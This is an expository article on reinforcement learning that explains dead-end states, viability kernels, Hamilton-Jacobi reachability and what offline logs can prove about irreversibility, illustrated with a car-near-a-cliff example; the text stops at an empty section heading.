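# Learning to recognise irreversible states from logged data

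## What makes a state irreversible?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a program that recommends treatments, learns from consequences which actions to take. Some situations the agent can reach allow no recovery. For example, a car heading for a wall may still be intact, and its driver still able to brake, when a collision is already certain. Researchers call such a situation a dead-end state. An agent that recognised dead-ends in time could avoid them, but letting it find them by entering them would be unacceptable in medicine or on a public road. The alternative is to recognise them from records of what other people or machines have done.

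### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the current situation, such as the position of a vehicle or the condition of a patient. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real agents often see only part of the true state (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*), and the assumption may then fail for what they do see.

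A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The value function of a policy gives the expected future reward from each state:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Value can differ sharply from immediate reward. In Bista's example, a drone serves a dense crowd of network users on a nearly empty battery. Staying put earns the most reward now but soon ends the mission.

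The discussion from here on uses a much smaller example. A car drives toward a cliff at speed v, with d free cells in front of it, and its state is the pair (d, v). At each step the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves that many cells at the new speed. The speed never drops below 0 because the car has no reverse gear. At d = 0 the car is on the last cell before the edge, and it goes over whenever a move is longer than d. For example, a driver who accelerates from (5, 2) moves three cells and arrives at (2, 3).

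### Learning without trying

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, so its errors must do little harm. If it crashes a virtual car, the simulation resets, as *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out. Outside the simulator, the same procedure could harm a patient, damage an industrial plant or endanger road users, the cases that *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists. Law and ethics rule out trial and error in most clinical settings. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, give this as their reason for working from the existing records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

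A few accidents would not be enough anyway. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Learnable Safety Measure* that their learner eventually identifies every unsafe action if it randomly samples all combinations of state and action without limit, including those that lead to crashes. They acknowledge that this condition is impractical.

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner runs no trials and works only from a fixed log. In the standard set-up of Chen and colleagues, each log entry (s, a, s′) records a state, the action that someone took there, and the state that followed. The policy that produced the entries is called the behaviour policy, and it might be the habits of a hospital's doctors or an older controller. How much the learner can learn depends on coverage, the extent to which the log contains the states and actions in question.

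When a log barely covers one state or action, adding data about others does not fix the problem. Chen and colleagues give a case with two actions whose average rewards are 1 and 0, with random noise on every observation. The log holds N − 1 trials of the better action and one trial of the worse one. A learner that chooses the action with the higher recorded average picks the worse action at least 7.5% of the time, however large N grows, because its estimate for that action rests on a single noisy trial. Steier (2026) concludes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the log contains no data about states that the best policy would visit.

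### The least failure probability

Suppose an engineer or a doctor has marked certain states as failure states, the ones that are themselves the bad outcome: death, a collision, a car over the edge. That part is usually easy. The harder part concerns the states that come before, and for those the central quantity is the least failure probability:

p*(s) = the minimum, over all policies, of the probability of ever entering a failure state from s

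The minimum runs over every possible policy, including those nobody has tried, so p* does not depend on the skill of any particular driver or doctor. It is also well defined, because Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *J-P*, prove that some policy attains the least expected total reward when there are finitely many actions, each with finitely many possible outcomes. The failure probability is the special case in which the agent collects 1 on first entering a failure state and nothing otherwise. That policy needs no memory or randomness. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) relies on the classical result that rules picking one fixed action per state are enough to optimise the probability of reaching a set of states.

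One can also read p* as a value function. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for failing and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, the best value it can attain from s is −p*(s). The method of Fatemi and colleagues relies on this identity.

A state with p*(s) = 1 is a dead-end state, where failure is certain whatever the agent does. A state with p*(s) = 0 is a viable state, and the set of all viable states is the viability kernel. Failure states trivially have p*(s) = 1, so the dead-ends of interest are those where the agent has not failed yet.

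The car has no states between these extremes. Its rules contain no chance, so a given sequence of choices always produces the same journey, and either some sequence keeps the car on the ground for good or none does. At (2, 3) none does. The car is undamaged, the driver has three choices at every step, and this is all they can lead to:

| State (d, v) | Driver's choice | New speed | What happens |
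|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | accelerate | 4 | over the edge |
| (2, 3) | hold | 3 | over the edge |
| (2, 3) | brake | 2 | moves 2 cells, to (0, 2) |
| (0, 2) | accelerate | 3 | over the edge |
| (0, 2) | hold | 2 | over the edge |
| (0, 2) | brake | 1 | over the edge |

From (2, 3), braking delays the crash by only one move. It brings the car to the last cell at speed 2, where even the slowest choice needs another cell. With one extra cell at the start, the car can stop. Braking three times from (3, 3) takes it through (1, 2) and (0, 1) to (0, 0), where it can stay forever. In general, a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells to stop. The driver at (5, 2) therefore made the crash unavoidable by accelerating, even though five cells of road remained and nothing looked wrong.

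If the road is icy, so that each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the speed unchanged, the car survives from (3, 3) only if three attempts in a row succeed. The probability of this is 0.9³ = 0.729, so p*(3, 3) = 0.271, and the state is neither viable nor a dead-end. State (2, 3) still has p* = 1, because the car would crash even with perfect brakes. A moving car might fail to brake any number of times in a row, so p* > 0 whenever v > 0, and the viability kernel shrinks to the states where the car is at a standstill.

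Requiring a failure probability of exactly zero is thus too strict for most noisy systems, and some researchers relax it. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, count a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Whether a state counts as viable then depends on the choice of T and δ. The car at (3, 3) on ice is viable for any T if δ = 0.3, but not if δ = 0.1 and T is three or more. In medicine a time limit matters because every patient eventually dies, so without one p* would be 1 for everyone. Fatemi and colleagues avoid this problem by ending each patient's trajectory at the last recorded observation.

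Cost-based scores can misrank states where a dead-end is possible but not certain. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers a state whose only action leads to a dead-end with probability 1 − ε. With a fixed penalty for entering a dead-end, this state can have a higher cost than the dead-end itself, and raising the penalty does not help. Scoring states by their least failure probability avoids this problem, because a dead-end scores 1 and no state can score higher.

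### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People use "irreversible" for a transition that nothing can undo, a state from which failure is certain, and a failure that has already happened. In every combination that matters here, one of these can occur without another.

A transition is irreversible if no policy can restore the earlier state afterwards, whether or not the change causes harm. The planning paper *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines irreversible actions similarly. Under its strict version of reversibility, some policy must always lead back to the original state, whatever the action's outcome. Under the weak version, a return from each outcome need only be possible. An action is irreversible if it is not even weakly reversible in any relevant state.

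By that standard, every change of state in the cliff example is irreversible, because the number of free cells never grows and a car that brakes from speed 1 to a standstill cannot regain speed 1 without using up another free cell. A rule against irreversible transitions would therefore forbid all driving, including moves that lose nothing that matters, such as rolling from (10, 0) to (9, 1).

Heim and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a toy spaceship that hovers under gravity, which is stronger near the ground. The ship has five states. In states 1, 2 and 3 it can stay aloft forever, but from state 3 only one action keeps it aloft, and it can never climb back to 1 or 2. In state 4 it has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing, and in state 5 it has crashed. State 3 is therefore viable even though it allows no return, while state 4 is a dead-end.

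Entering a dead-end is always irreversible. If some policy had any chance of returning the agent to a state with p* below 1, the agent could follow it and then switch to the best policy from there. It would then have a positive probability of avoiding failure, which contradicts the dead-end's p* = 1. Inside a dead-end, though, individual moves may be reversible, so the agent need not look stuck. A robot in a locked room can pace back and forth until its battery runs out. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes the agent as continuing to interact with its environment along a dead-end trajectory until the undesired end arrives.

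*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes failure as irreversible once it has happened and models unsafe states as sinks, which the system never leaves. This is realistic for a collision but a simplification for a toppled robot that someone can set upright. The simplification is harmless because p* counts only the first entry into failure.

The literature does little to distinguish these meanings. Eisele and colleagues complain that authors use "safe states" inconsistently. In their terms, a car on a slope that its engine is too weak to climb back up is safe because it has not crashed yet, but unviable because it will crash. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use "irrecoverable" for a car that can no longer stop before hitting a pedestrian, and they group it with the unsafe states. *When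 to Ask for Help* (2022) uses "irreversible states" for a region that the agent can never leave. In *TW-CRL* (2025), trap states are those from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, though it may never come to harm.

Some of these differences affect results as well as wording. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the viability kernel as the states from which the system can avoid failure almost surely, and describes every state outside it as leading to failure in finite time. That description is correct when the rules involve no chance, but on the icy road it would make (3, 3) a dead-end despite its 73% chance of survival. For agents built on language models, *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would cost too much, so the label depends partly on a budget.

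### What the log has to settle

A learner has a log of states, actions and the states that followed, with the failure states marked. It has no access to the transition rule and cannot run trials. The problem is to determine for which states it can establish whether p*(s) is 0, 1 or somewhere between, and with what probability of error.

It is hard to estimate p* from a log because p* is defined as a minimum over all possible policies, and the log shows only what happened under the behaviour policy. If a hundred drivers reach (3, 3) on a dry road and none brakes, all hundred go over the edge, just as they would from (2, 3).

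## How is the point of no return computed when the rules are known?

An engineer who knows the transition rule can find the point of no return without observing any accidents, by working backward from the failure states. This gives the correct answer, which a learner with only a log tries to approximate. One of the two main methods, viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed, works with sets of states. The other, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, comes from optimal control and game theory and gives each state a number.

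### Shrinking the set of survivors

Suppose first that the rules involve no chance. The calculation starts with K(0), the set of all states that are not failures. It removes every state in which all actions lead out of the set, and then does the same with the smaller set:

K(k+1) = K(k) ∩ Pre(K(k))

Here Pre(K) is the set of states with at least one action that leads into K. After k rounds, K(k) contains exactly the states from which the agent can avoid failure for k steps. No round removes a viable state, because a viable state has an action that leads to another viable state.

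For the car on the dry road, each set comes down to a number of free cells that the car needs at each speed:

| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

A car at speed 4 moves 3 cells even if it brakes, so the required distance after round 1 is 3 cells. The car is then at speed 3, for which round 1 gave a requirement of 2 cells, so round 2 raises the total to 5. Round 3 raises it to 6, and later rounds leave it unchanged. In general, the requirement for speed v settles at (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2, the stopping distance from the previous section.

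The sets shrink towards the kernel with each round, so a calculation that stops early counts some unsafe states as safe. After two rounds, (5, 4) still counts as safe, although braking from there leads to the dead end (2, 3).

Once a round removes no states, the remaining set is the viability kernel, as *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) notes. With finitely many states, this must eventually happen because each earlier round removes at least one. With infinitely many, the set may keep shrinking forever, and the states that survive every round may include some that are not viable. For example, an agent might pick any whole number n and then fail n steps later. Its starting state stays in every K(k) because it can pick an n large enough to outlast any given number of steps, but the state is not viable because the agent always fails eventually.

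This problem cannot arise if each state has finitely many actions. A state that belongs to every K(k) then has an action that leads into K(k) for infinitely many values of k. The sets are nested, so that action leads into all of them. The agent can take it, apply the same reasoning in the next state, and continue forever without failing.

Real cars and robots have continuous positions and speeds, so a computer has to work on a grid. The usual method is an algorithm by Patrick Saint-Pierre. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) describes it step by step. The algorithm predicts where each action takes the system from each grid point during a short time step. The predicted state rarely falls exactly on another grid point, so the algorithm treats every grid point within a small radius of it as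 a possible successor. The radius accounts for the grid spacing and the error from treating the motion as a straight line. In each round, the algorithm keeps a grid point if at least one action has at least one successor in the current set.

The method needs a bounded region and dynamics that change only gradually from one state to the next (Lipschitz continuity). Its result then converges to the true kernel as the grid spacing and time step shrink together in the right way. On any actual grid, the result generally includes some states that are not viable, which is dangerous because those states are treated as safe.

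### From a set to a margin

The kernel gives only a yes or a no for each state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability adds how close the call is. Let g(s) measure how badly state s violates the safety requirement, with positive values for failure states. The value of a state is then

V(s) = the minimum, over all policies, of the largest g(sₜ) at any time t from s onward

The value V(s) is the worst violation the agent will incur from state s if it acts as well as possible. The state is viable if V(s) ≤ 0, and failure is unavoidable if V(s) > 0. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite sign, so larger values mean more safety.

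For the car, let g = −d, and let d become negative beyond the edge, so that d = −1 means one cell too far. A car that brakes throughout travels v(v − 1)/2 cells, which gives

V(d, v) = v(v − 1)/2 − d

At (5, 2) the value is −4, so the driver has four cells to spare. Braking keeps the value at −4, holding the speed raises it to −2, and accelerating raises it to +1. A safety filter can use these values to block only the actions that lead to a positive value, which at (5, 2) means blocking only acceleration.

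The value satisfies an equation that links each state to its successors:

V(s) = max{ g(s), min over actions of V(s′) }

The worst violation is the larger of the present one and the one that lies ahead after the best action. Starting with V = g and repeatedly applying the right-hand side solves the equation. At speed 4 this produces 3 − d, then 5 − d, then 6 − d. After k rounds the states with V ≤ 0 are exactly those in K(k), so the two methods do the same calculation and differ only in how much they record.

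The starting point matters because the equation has other solutions. For example, if no violation exceeds 100, V = 100 everywhere also satisfies it. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) relies on the result that the iteration finds the kernel of its starting set if its initial guess overestimates which states are safe. The value can also jump between neighbouring states, which is one reason some versions, including several used for learning, add a discount factor.

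Heim and colleagues instead grade each state with a safety measure that counts the actions that keep the agent inside the kernel, or takes their volume if actions are continuous. At speed 3, the car has no such action with fewer than 3 free cells, one with 3 to 5, two with 6 to 9, and all three with 10 or more. States (3, 3) and (5, 3) have the same score, although their margins differ by two cells, because the driver must brake immediately in both.

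A learner can estimate this measure without the transition rule. When it tries an action, it sets that action's score to its current estimate for the resulting state, or to 0 if it crashes. Low scores spread backward from crashes, much as the set iteration removes states round by round. The learner has to start with scores that are too high, because otherwise it might reject viable actions.

Heim and colleagues' practical version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to every estimate. The method computes scores from an optimistic set of actions but picks what to try from a more cautious one. This reduced failures in simulation, but the estimates are no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth. *Viability of Future Actions* extends the idea to whole policies. Rewarding a policy for randomness steers it away from states with few viable actions, because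 a safe policy can't act very randomly there.

### Tubes and worst cases

Work on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability often describes the states past the point of no return, called the backward reachable tube. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define it as the states from which the system will enter the failure set within a given time, whatever the controls, under the worst possible disturbance. With no disturbance and no time limit, the tube is everything outside the viability kernel.

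Safety analysis needs the tube rather than the backward reachable set, because the set only covers failure at one particular moment, whereas the tube covers every moment up to then. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. If the pilots cannot avoid coming too close after five minutes but are well apart again after ten, their starting state belongs to the ten-minute tube but not to the ten-minute set.

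Papers also differ on how to classify states on the boundary, where the value is exactly zero. Park and Tu put them in the tube, and Wang and colleagues count them as safe. In a continuous system the choice affects only a thin surface, but in the cliff example it determines whether (3, 3), where V = 0 and the car stops on the last cell, counts as safe.

Disturbances change the meaning of the tube more seriously. Bansal and colleagues treat the disturbance as a second player who tries to cause failure and can respond at every instant to what the first player does. Suppose this opponent can use the ice to make one braking attempt fail, and can choose which one. A failure on the first attempt adds the most distance, because the car is then at its fastest and travels v extra cells. The car now needs v(v + 1)/2 cells to be safe, so at speed 3 it needs 6 cells instead of 3.

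State (3, 3) therefore lies in this worst-case tube, yet on the icy road from the previous section, the car survives from there 73% of the time. The tube includes states where failure is possible but not certain, so anyone who treats them all as dead-ends will give up on agents that still have a good chance of surviving.

### Staying safe and getting back

Viability theory distinguishes avoiding bad states from reaching a target. For the latter, it uses the capture basin, which Kittel and colleagues define as the set of states from which the system can reach a target set in finite time. The calculation starts with the target set and repeatedly adds states that have an action leading into the current set. The set grows outward from the target, so stopping early makes it too small.

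One can approximate the kernel cautiously by choosing a target where the agent can remain forever, such as a standstill, and adding only states that can reach it without failing on the way. Every state in the resulting basin is viable. For the car, the basin fills the whole kernel, because a car on a finite road survives only by stopping. Heim and colleagues note that the basin and the kernel often coincide in practice, but not always. For example, a walking robot behind an obstacle may be unable to reach its destination but still be in no danger of falling.

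In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) work out the possible combinations in detail, with the management of the Earth's climate and ecosystems in mind. They compare the state to a boat on a river, where desirable stretches are in the sun and undesirable ones are in the dark. The boat drifts with the current unless the crew rows, and rowing does not help in the rapids.

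| Region | Prospects of a boat there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | stays in the sun without rowing |
| Glade | can reach a shelter without leaving the sun |
| Lake | can stay in the sun by rowing, but can reach a shelter only through the dark |
| Backwater | can stay in the sun by rowing, but can never reach a shelter |
| Rest of upstream and downstream | is in the dark or must pass through it, but can reach a place where it can stay in the sun |
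| Eddy | can return to the sun again and again, but never for good |
| Abyss | cannot avoid ending up in the dark forever |
| Trench | is in the dark and can never leave it |

The first four regions together correspond to the viability kernel of the sunny part. The boat must eventually enter the dark from every sunny state outside them. If all dark states count as failures, the least failure probability p* is 1 for each of these outside states. Some crews can later return to the sun for good and others cannot, but p* does not distinguish these cases because it counts only the first entry into failure.

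When failure is permanent, as with death, the distinction disappears and every sunny state outside the kernel belongs to an abyss. In the cliff example, if the default is to hold the current speed, a standing car is in a shelter, a moving car that can still stop is in a glade, and a car that can no longer stop is in an abyss.

Kittel and colleagues computed such regions for a small model of the world economy with three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. They found a backwater, a region where restraining growth keeps carbon within the chosen limit but the restraint can never end, because the model's carbon taxes and subsidies are too weak to make renewable energy competitive. The model is far too simple for a forecast, but it illustrates how a system can avoid failure indefinitely and still permanently lose the ability to do so without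 intervention.

### When outcomes are uncertain

When the rules involve chance, an action may have several possible outcomes, and certain survival and certain failure need separate calculations. The shrinking iteration finds the states with p* = 0 in a finite system if it keeps a state only when some action has *all* its possible outcomes inside the set. A second calculation finds the dead-ends by starting from these viable states and repeatedly adding every state with an action that has *any* chance of leading into the set. The states never added, apart from the failures themselves, are the dead-ends.

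The second step works because an agent in a finite system cannot run risks forever and survive. If it has a positive chance of never failing, it must have a positive chance of reaching the kernel, where it is completely safe. An agent with no chance of reaching the kernel is therefore certain to fail eventually. On the icy road, the first step leaves only cars at a standstill. The second adds every moving car with at least v(v − 1)/2 free cells, so the dead-ends are the same as on the dry road.

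Neither calculation uses the size of any probability. It is enough to know which transitions can happen. For the states in between, the probabilities matter, and a third iteration finds them. Let p₀ be 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere, and for all other states repeat

pₖ₊₁(s) = min over actions of the expected pₖ(s′)

The lowest probability of failing within k steps is pₖ(s), which rises toward p*(s) as k grows. At (3, 3) on ice, it is 0 within one step, because even a failed braking attempt takes the car only to the last cell. It is 0.19 within two steps and 0.271 within three or more.

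Eisele and colleagues assume noise of unlimited size and conclude that they can say nothing about safety over an infinite time. If every step carries a risk of at least 0.1% whatever the agent does, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. Over an unlimited time, p* = 1 for every state, so it no longer separates safe states from doomed ones. The time limit T and tolerated risk δ from the previous section make it possible to separate them again.

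The definition of a dead-end needs its own tolerance. Eisele and colleagues' definition implies only that the risk exceeds δ in states outside their kernel, though they describe failure there as unavoidable with high probability. With δ = 0.1, these states include (3, 3), where the car usually survives. A relaxed dead-end would be a state where even the best policy fails within T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

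### How far ahead to look

A time limit is harmless if an agent in a dead-end always fails before the limit runs out. Thomas and colleagues assume that, for some number H*, every sequence of actions from any dead-end leads to failure within H* steps. The set iteration then reaches the kernel after at most H* rounds. For the car, a dead-end at speed v ends in a crash within v − 1 moves, so a speed limit of 4 gives H* = 3. Without a speed limit, no H* exists. The assumption suits braking cars better than the robot in the locked room, whose battery may last for thousands of steps.

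The size of H* also determines how severely a designer must punish failure. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, an agent that has failed receives a reward of −C at every later step. They prove that the best policy avoids dead-ends whenever it can if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. The bound grows quickly because discounting shrinks a distant punishment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if H* = 10, 1.7 if H* = 100, and about 23,000 if H* = 1,000. A designer who underestimates H* may thus train an agent that accepts a certain but distant failure for the rewards it can collect first. Looking further ahead has a drawback too when the agent has had to learn its model of the world, since errors in the predictions accumulate with every step.

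*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that samples many possible plans and rejects those it cannot prove safe up to a fixed time. In a simulated car race, it crashed in 26 of 540 runs, against 141 for a version that ignored disturbances. In 25 of the 26 crashes, the car had started so close to the edge of the track that the planner never found a safe plan. Gould, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the horizon was too short in the other crash, so a plan that was safe up to the time limit left the car with no safe way to continue, as two rounds of look-ahead would at (5, 4).

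### The cost of a grid

The cliff example has two state variables, and a table for it fits on a page. With M grid points per variable, n variables require Mⁿ points. For M = 101, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives 10,201 points for two variables, more than 10⁸ for four, and more than 10¹² for six. Storing one number per point for six variables takes several terabytes. A robot arm needs at least two variables per joint, for position and speed, so an arm with three joints needs a table at least that large.

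Gould and colleagues timed the computation of the Hamilton-Jacobi value on a powerful workstation. It took more than 38 hours for a car model with three variables. For a model with six variables, they had to use a coarser grid, and the computation still took more than 115 hours. The resulting controller crashed before completing three laps because the values it interpolated between grid points were too imprecise.

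Some systems split into smaller parts that a computer can handle separately, and Bansal and colleagues report exact results of this kind for a ten-variable model of a four-rotor drone. For systems that do not split, researchers use methods that need no grid but give less certain results. Park and Tu train a neural network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and its accuracy depends heavily on which states they sample for training. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses random sampling for a 45-variable pursuit game among 15 rockets, where a grid would need about 10⁹⁰ cells. The method uses 7.2 megabytes of memory per iteration, but nobody can certify its accuracy because there is no reference solution to compare against.

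Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a change of gear. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that their exact reachable set is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can compute it for all such systems, even with complete knowledge of the rules and unlimited computing power.

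## What can a log prove about a state nobody recovered from?

The backward calculation needs to know where every action leads, and a log supplies this only for actions that someone took.

### What failures and recoveries imply

Let p_b(s) be the probability of failure from state s under the behaviour policy. A learner can estimate it by counting how many recorded visits to s ended in failure. The behaviour policy is one of the policies over which p* takes the minimum, so

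p*(s) ≤ p_b(s)

A low failure rate in the log therefore implies a low p*, but a failure rate of 100% is compatible with any value of p*.

If even one car survived from (3, 3), some policy has a chance of surviving from there, so the state is not a dead-end, however many other cars crashed. If the rules are deterministic, the state is also viable. But the log has to continue until the car stops. A car that brakes twice from (5, 4) is still intact at (0, 2), where a crash is already certain.

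*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) applies the same reasoning to tasks that end in either success or failure. In the paper, an action is feasible if the best policy still has some chance of success after it, and catastrophic otherwise. Every action in a successful trial must therefore be feasible. We can't tell from a failed trial which of its actions were catastrophic, or whether any were, because bad luck could have caused the failure.

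A learner can improve on p_b by combining trips. Suppose one driver brakes from (6, 4) to (3, 3), then holds the speed and crashes. Another driver starts at (3, 3) and brakes to a standstill. Nobody in the log survived from (6, 4), but the two records together prove that a driver could. This relies on the Markov assumption that how a car reached (3, 3) makes no difference to what happens next. Let p_log(s) be the lowest failure probability of any policy that takes only logged actions. With enough data the learner can estimate it, and

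p*(s) ≤ p_log(s) ≤ p_b(s)

Combining trips also reduces the amount of data needed. A driver who picks actions at random from (45, 10) survives only by braking ten times in a row, which happens once in 59,049 trips. A learner that combines trips needs only one record of braking at each of the ten states along the way. Methods that reweight whole trajectories can need exponentially more data as trajectories get longer, a problem Jiang and Xie (2025) call the curse of horizon in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. Methods that use states can avoid this problem.

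Even when the log is rich, a state's estimated risk depends on the policy used to judge it. Some safe-learning methods use the policy that is still learning the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, compare this to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. If an expert can take over in time, the beginner's lack of skill is no reason to avoid those roads. They therefore train a separate recovery policy that only tries to avoid failure, and judge each state by that policy's risk.

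In deterministic environments where every dead-end leads to failure within H steps, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best recovery policy's discounted risk is 0 in safe states and at least γ^(H−1) in dead-ends, so a threshold between these values separates the two exactly. The proof assumes that the learner has found the best recovery policy, but a learner limited to a log can only find the best one among the actions tried. In one of their simulated navigation tasks, judging states by the recovery policy overrode 0.9% of a trained agent's actions, while the older approach overrode 42%. Neither approach had an accident in 500 test episodes.

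### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose no driver in the log ever braked at speed 3 or more. In world A, the brakes work normally, but in world B, braking at those speeds leaves the speed unchanged. The worlds differ only in what braking does at speeds where nobody braked, so drivers with the same habits produce the same log in both.

In world A, a driver at (3, 3) can brake and stop on the last cell. In world B, braking takes the car to (0, 3), and every action from there sends it over the edge. The true value of p*(3, 3) is therefore 0 in world A and 1 in world B. A learner that always gives the same answer for the same log must be wrong in one of them.

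Guessing at random does not help. If the learner answers "dead-end" with probability q, it is wrong with probability q in world A and 1 − q in world B, and at least one of these is 50% or more. A larger log from the same drivers doesn't help either, because it would still be the same in both worlds. There are also worlds in between, where the brakes work with probability w at speed 3. In these worlds p*(3, 3) = 1 − w, so the log is compatible with every value of p*(3, 3) from 0 to 1.

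A log in which nobody undid a change does not prove that the change is irreversible. Suppose the last worker to leave a warehouse closes the door each evening, and the recording ends there. The log contains hundreds of closings and no openings, but the door is easy to open. A learner that assumes a change is irreversible because the log never shows it being undone would misclassify closing the door.

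### What a proof would take

A log can prove that a state is a dead-end if it contains every action at that state and at every state that could follow. Proving that a state is viable takes much less, because one successful route is enough. When the rules involve no chance, one record of each action is sufficient, and the cost of each proof is easy to count:

| State | Status | Log entries needed | Entries that end in a crash |
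|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | viable | 5 | 0 |
| (5, 4) | dead-end | 15 | 11 |

To prove that the car can stop safely from (6, 4), the log must contain four successive braking moves and one entry in which the stationary car stays where it is. To prove that (5, 4), with one fewer free cell, is a dead-end, the log must contain all three actions at five different states, and 11 of those 15 records are crashes. Good drivers would produce few of these records because they avoid such states.

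When outcomes depend on chance, even an action that someone has tried needs many trials to show that it rarely leads to recovery. If 200 attempts produce no recoveries, the chance of recovery is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, because a higher chance would produce at least one recovery in 200 attempts more than 95% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a recovery, and no finite number of attempts can lower it to zero.

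The 1.5% limit applies to the mixture of actions that people tried and whatever they did afterwards. If they divided 200 attempts equally among 20 actions, the limit for each action is about 26%. There is no limit for an action that nobody tried. Later mistakes can also hide a good action. If 200 drivers correctly brake from (6, 4) to (3, 3) but then hold their speed, all 200 crash.

### Optimism and pessimism about untried actions

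A learner that has to give an answer must assume something about the actions missing from the log. An optimistic learner treats them as escapes, which gives a lower bound on p*, while a pessimistic one treats them as fatal, which gives the upper bound p_log. If the bounds agree, the log determines p*. In the log without braking, the bounds at (3, 3) are 0 and 1.

An optimistic learner classifies (3, 3) correctly in world A but misses the dead-end in world B. A pessimistic learner makes the opposite error, and it also mistakes unfamiliar states for irreversible ones, even when they are far from danger. For example, it treats (50, 3) as a dead-end because no logged driver slowed down from speed 3.

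Which error is worse depends on whether the agent is already in the state. An agent loses little by staying out of (3, 3), but once there, it loses its only chance to recover if it does not try the brakes. For this reason, the method of Zhang and colleagues does not rely on estimates for unfamiliar actions when learning how risky states are, but lets the recovery policy try such an action if every familiar one is unsafe. A version limited to familiar actions was unsafe because the data contained no safe action for some states.

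Pessimism can also protect an agent that has learned nothing explicit about safety. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them with deliberately wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Many of these agents still performed well. On a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, some stayed upright longer than the policy that produced the data.

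Li and colleagues' explanation is that a pessimistic learner avoids actions that will eventually take it outside the data, which they call a survival instinct. In effect, it looks for the viability kernel of the log, treating leaving the data as failure. One of their examples is a grid with a key and some lava. Each recording stops early if the agent touches the lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The agent can therefore remain within the data for good only by avoiding the lava and reaching the key, even if the reward is zero everywhere. An agent that merely imitates the data fails because it also copies actions that lead to where recordings stop.

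Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, visit only safe states if the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay within those states. They also tested a simple application of this idea on a safety benchmark by deleting every transition that incurred a cost and training ordinary offline learners on the rest. The agents generally incurred low costs, except on one family of tasks.

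The effect depends on how people collected the data. In the logs of a simulated running robot, every recording lasted 1,000 steps however badly the robot ran. Agents trained on these logs with wrong rewards usually did no better than the data or simple imitation. Varied data can also weaken the effect, because they contain more ways to stay within the log, including bad ones. The survival instinct therefore helps an agent avoid dead-ends without recognising them. In the log without braking, it would avoid both (2, 3) and (50, 3).

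### Hidden reasons for the logged choices

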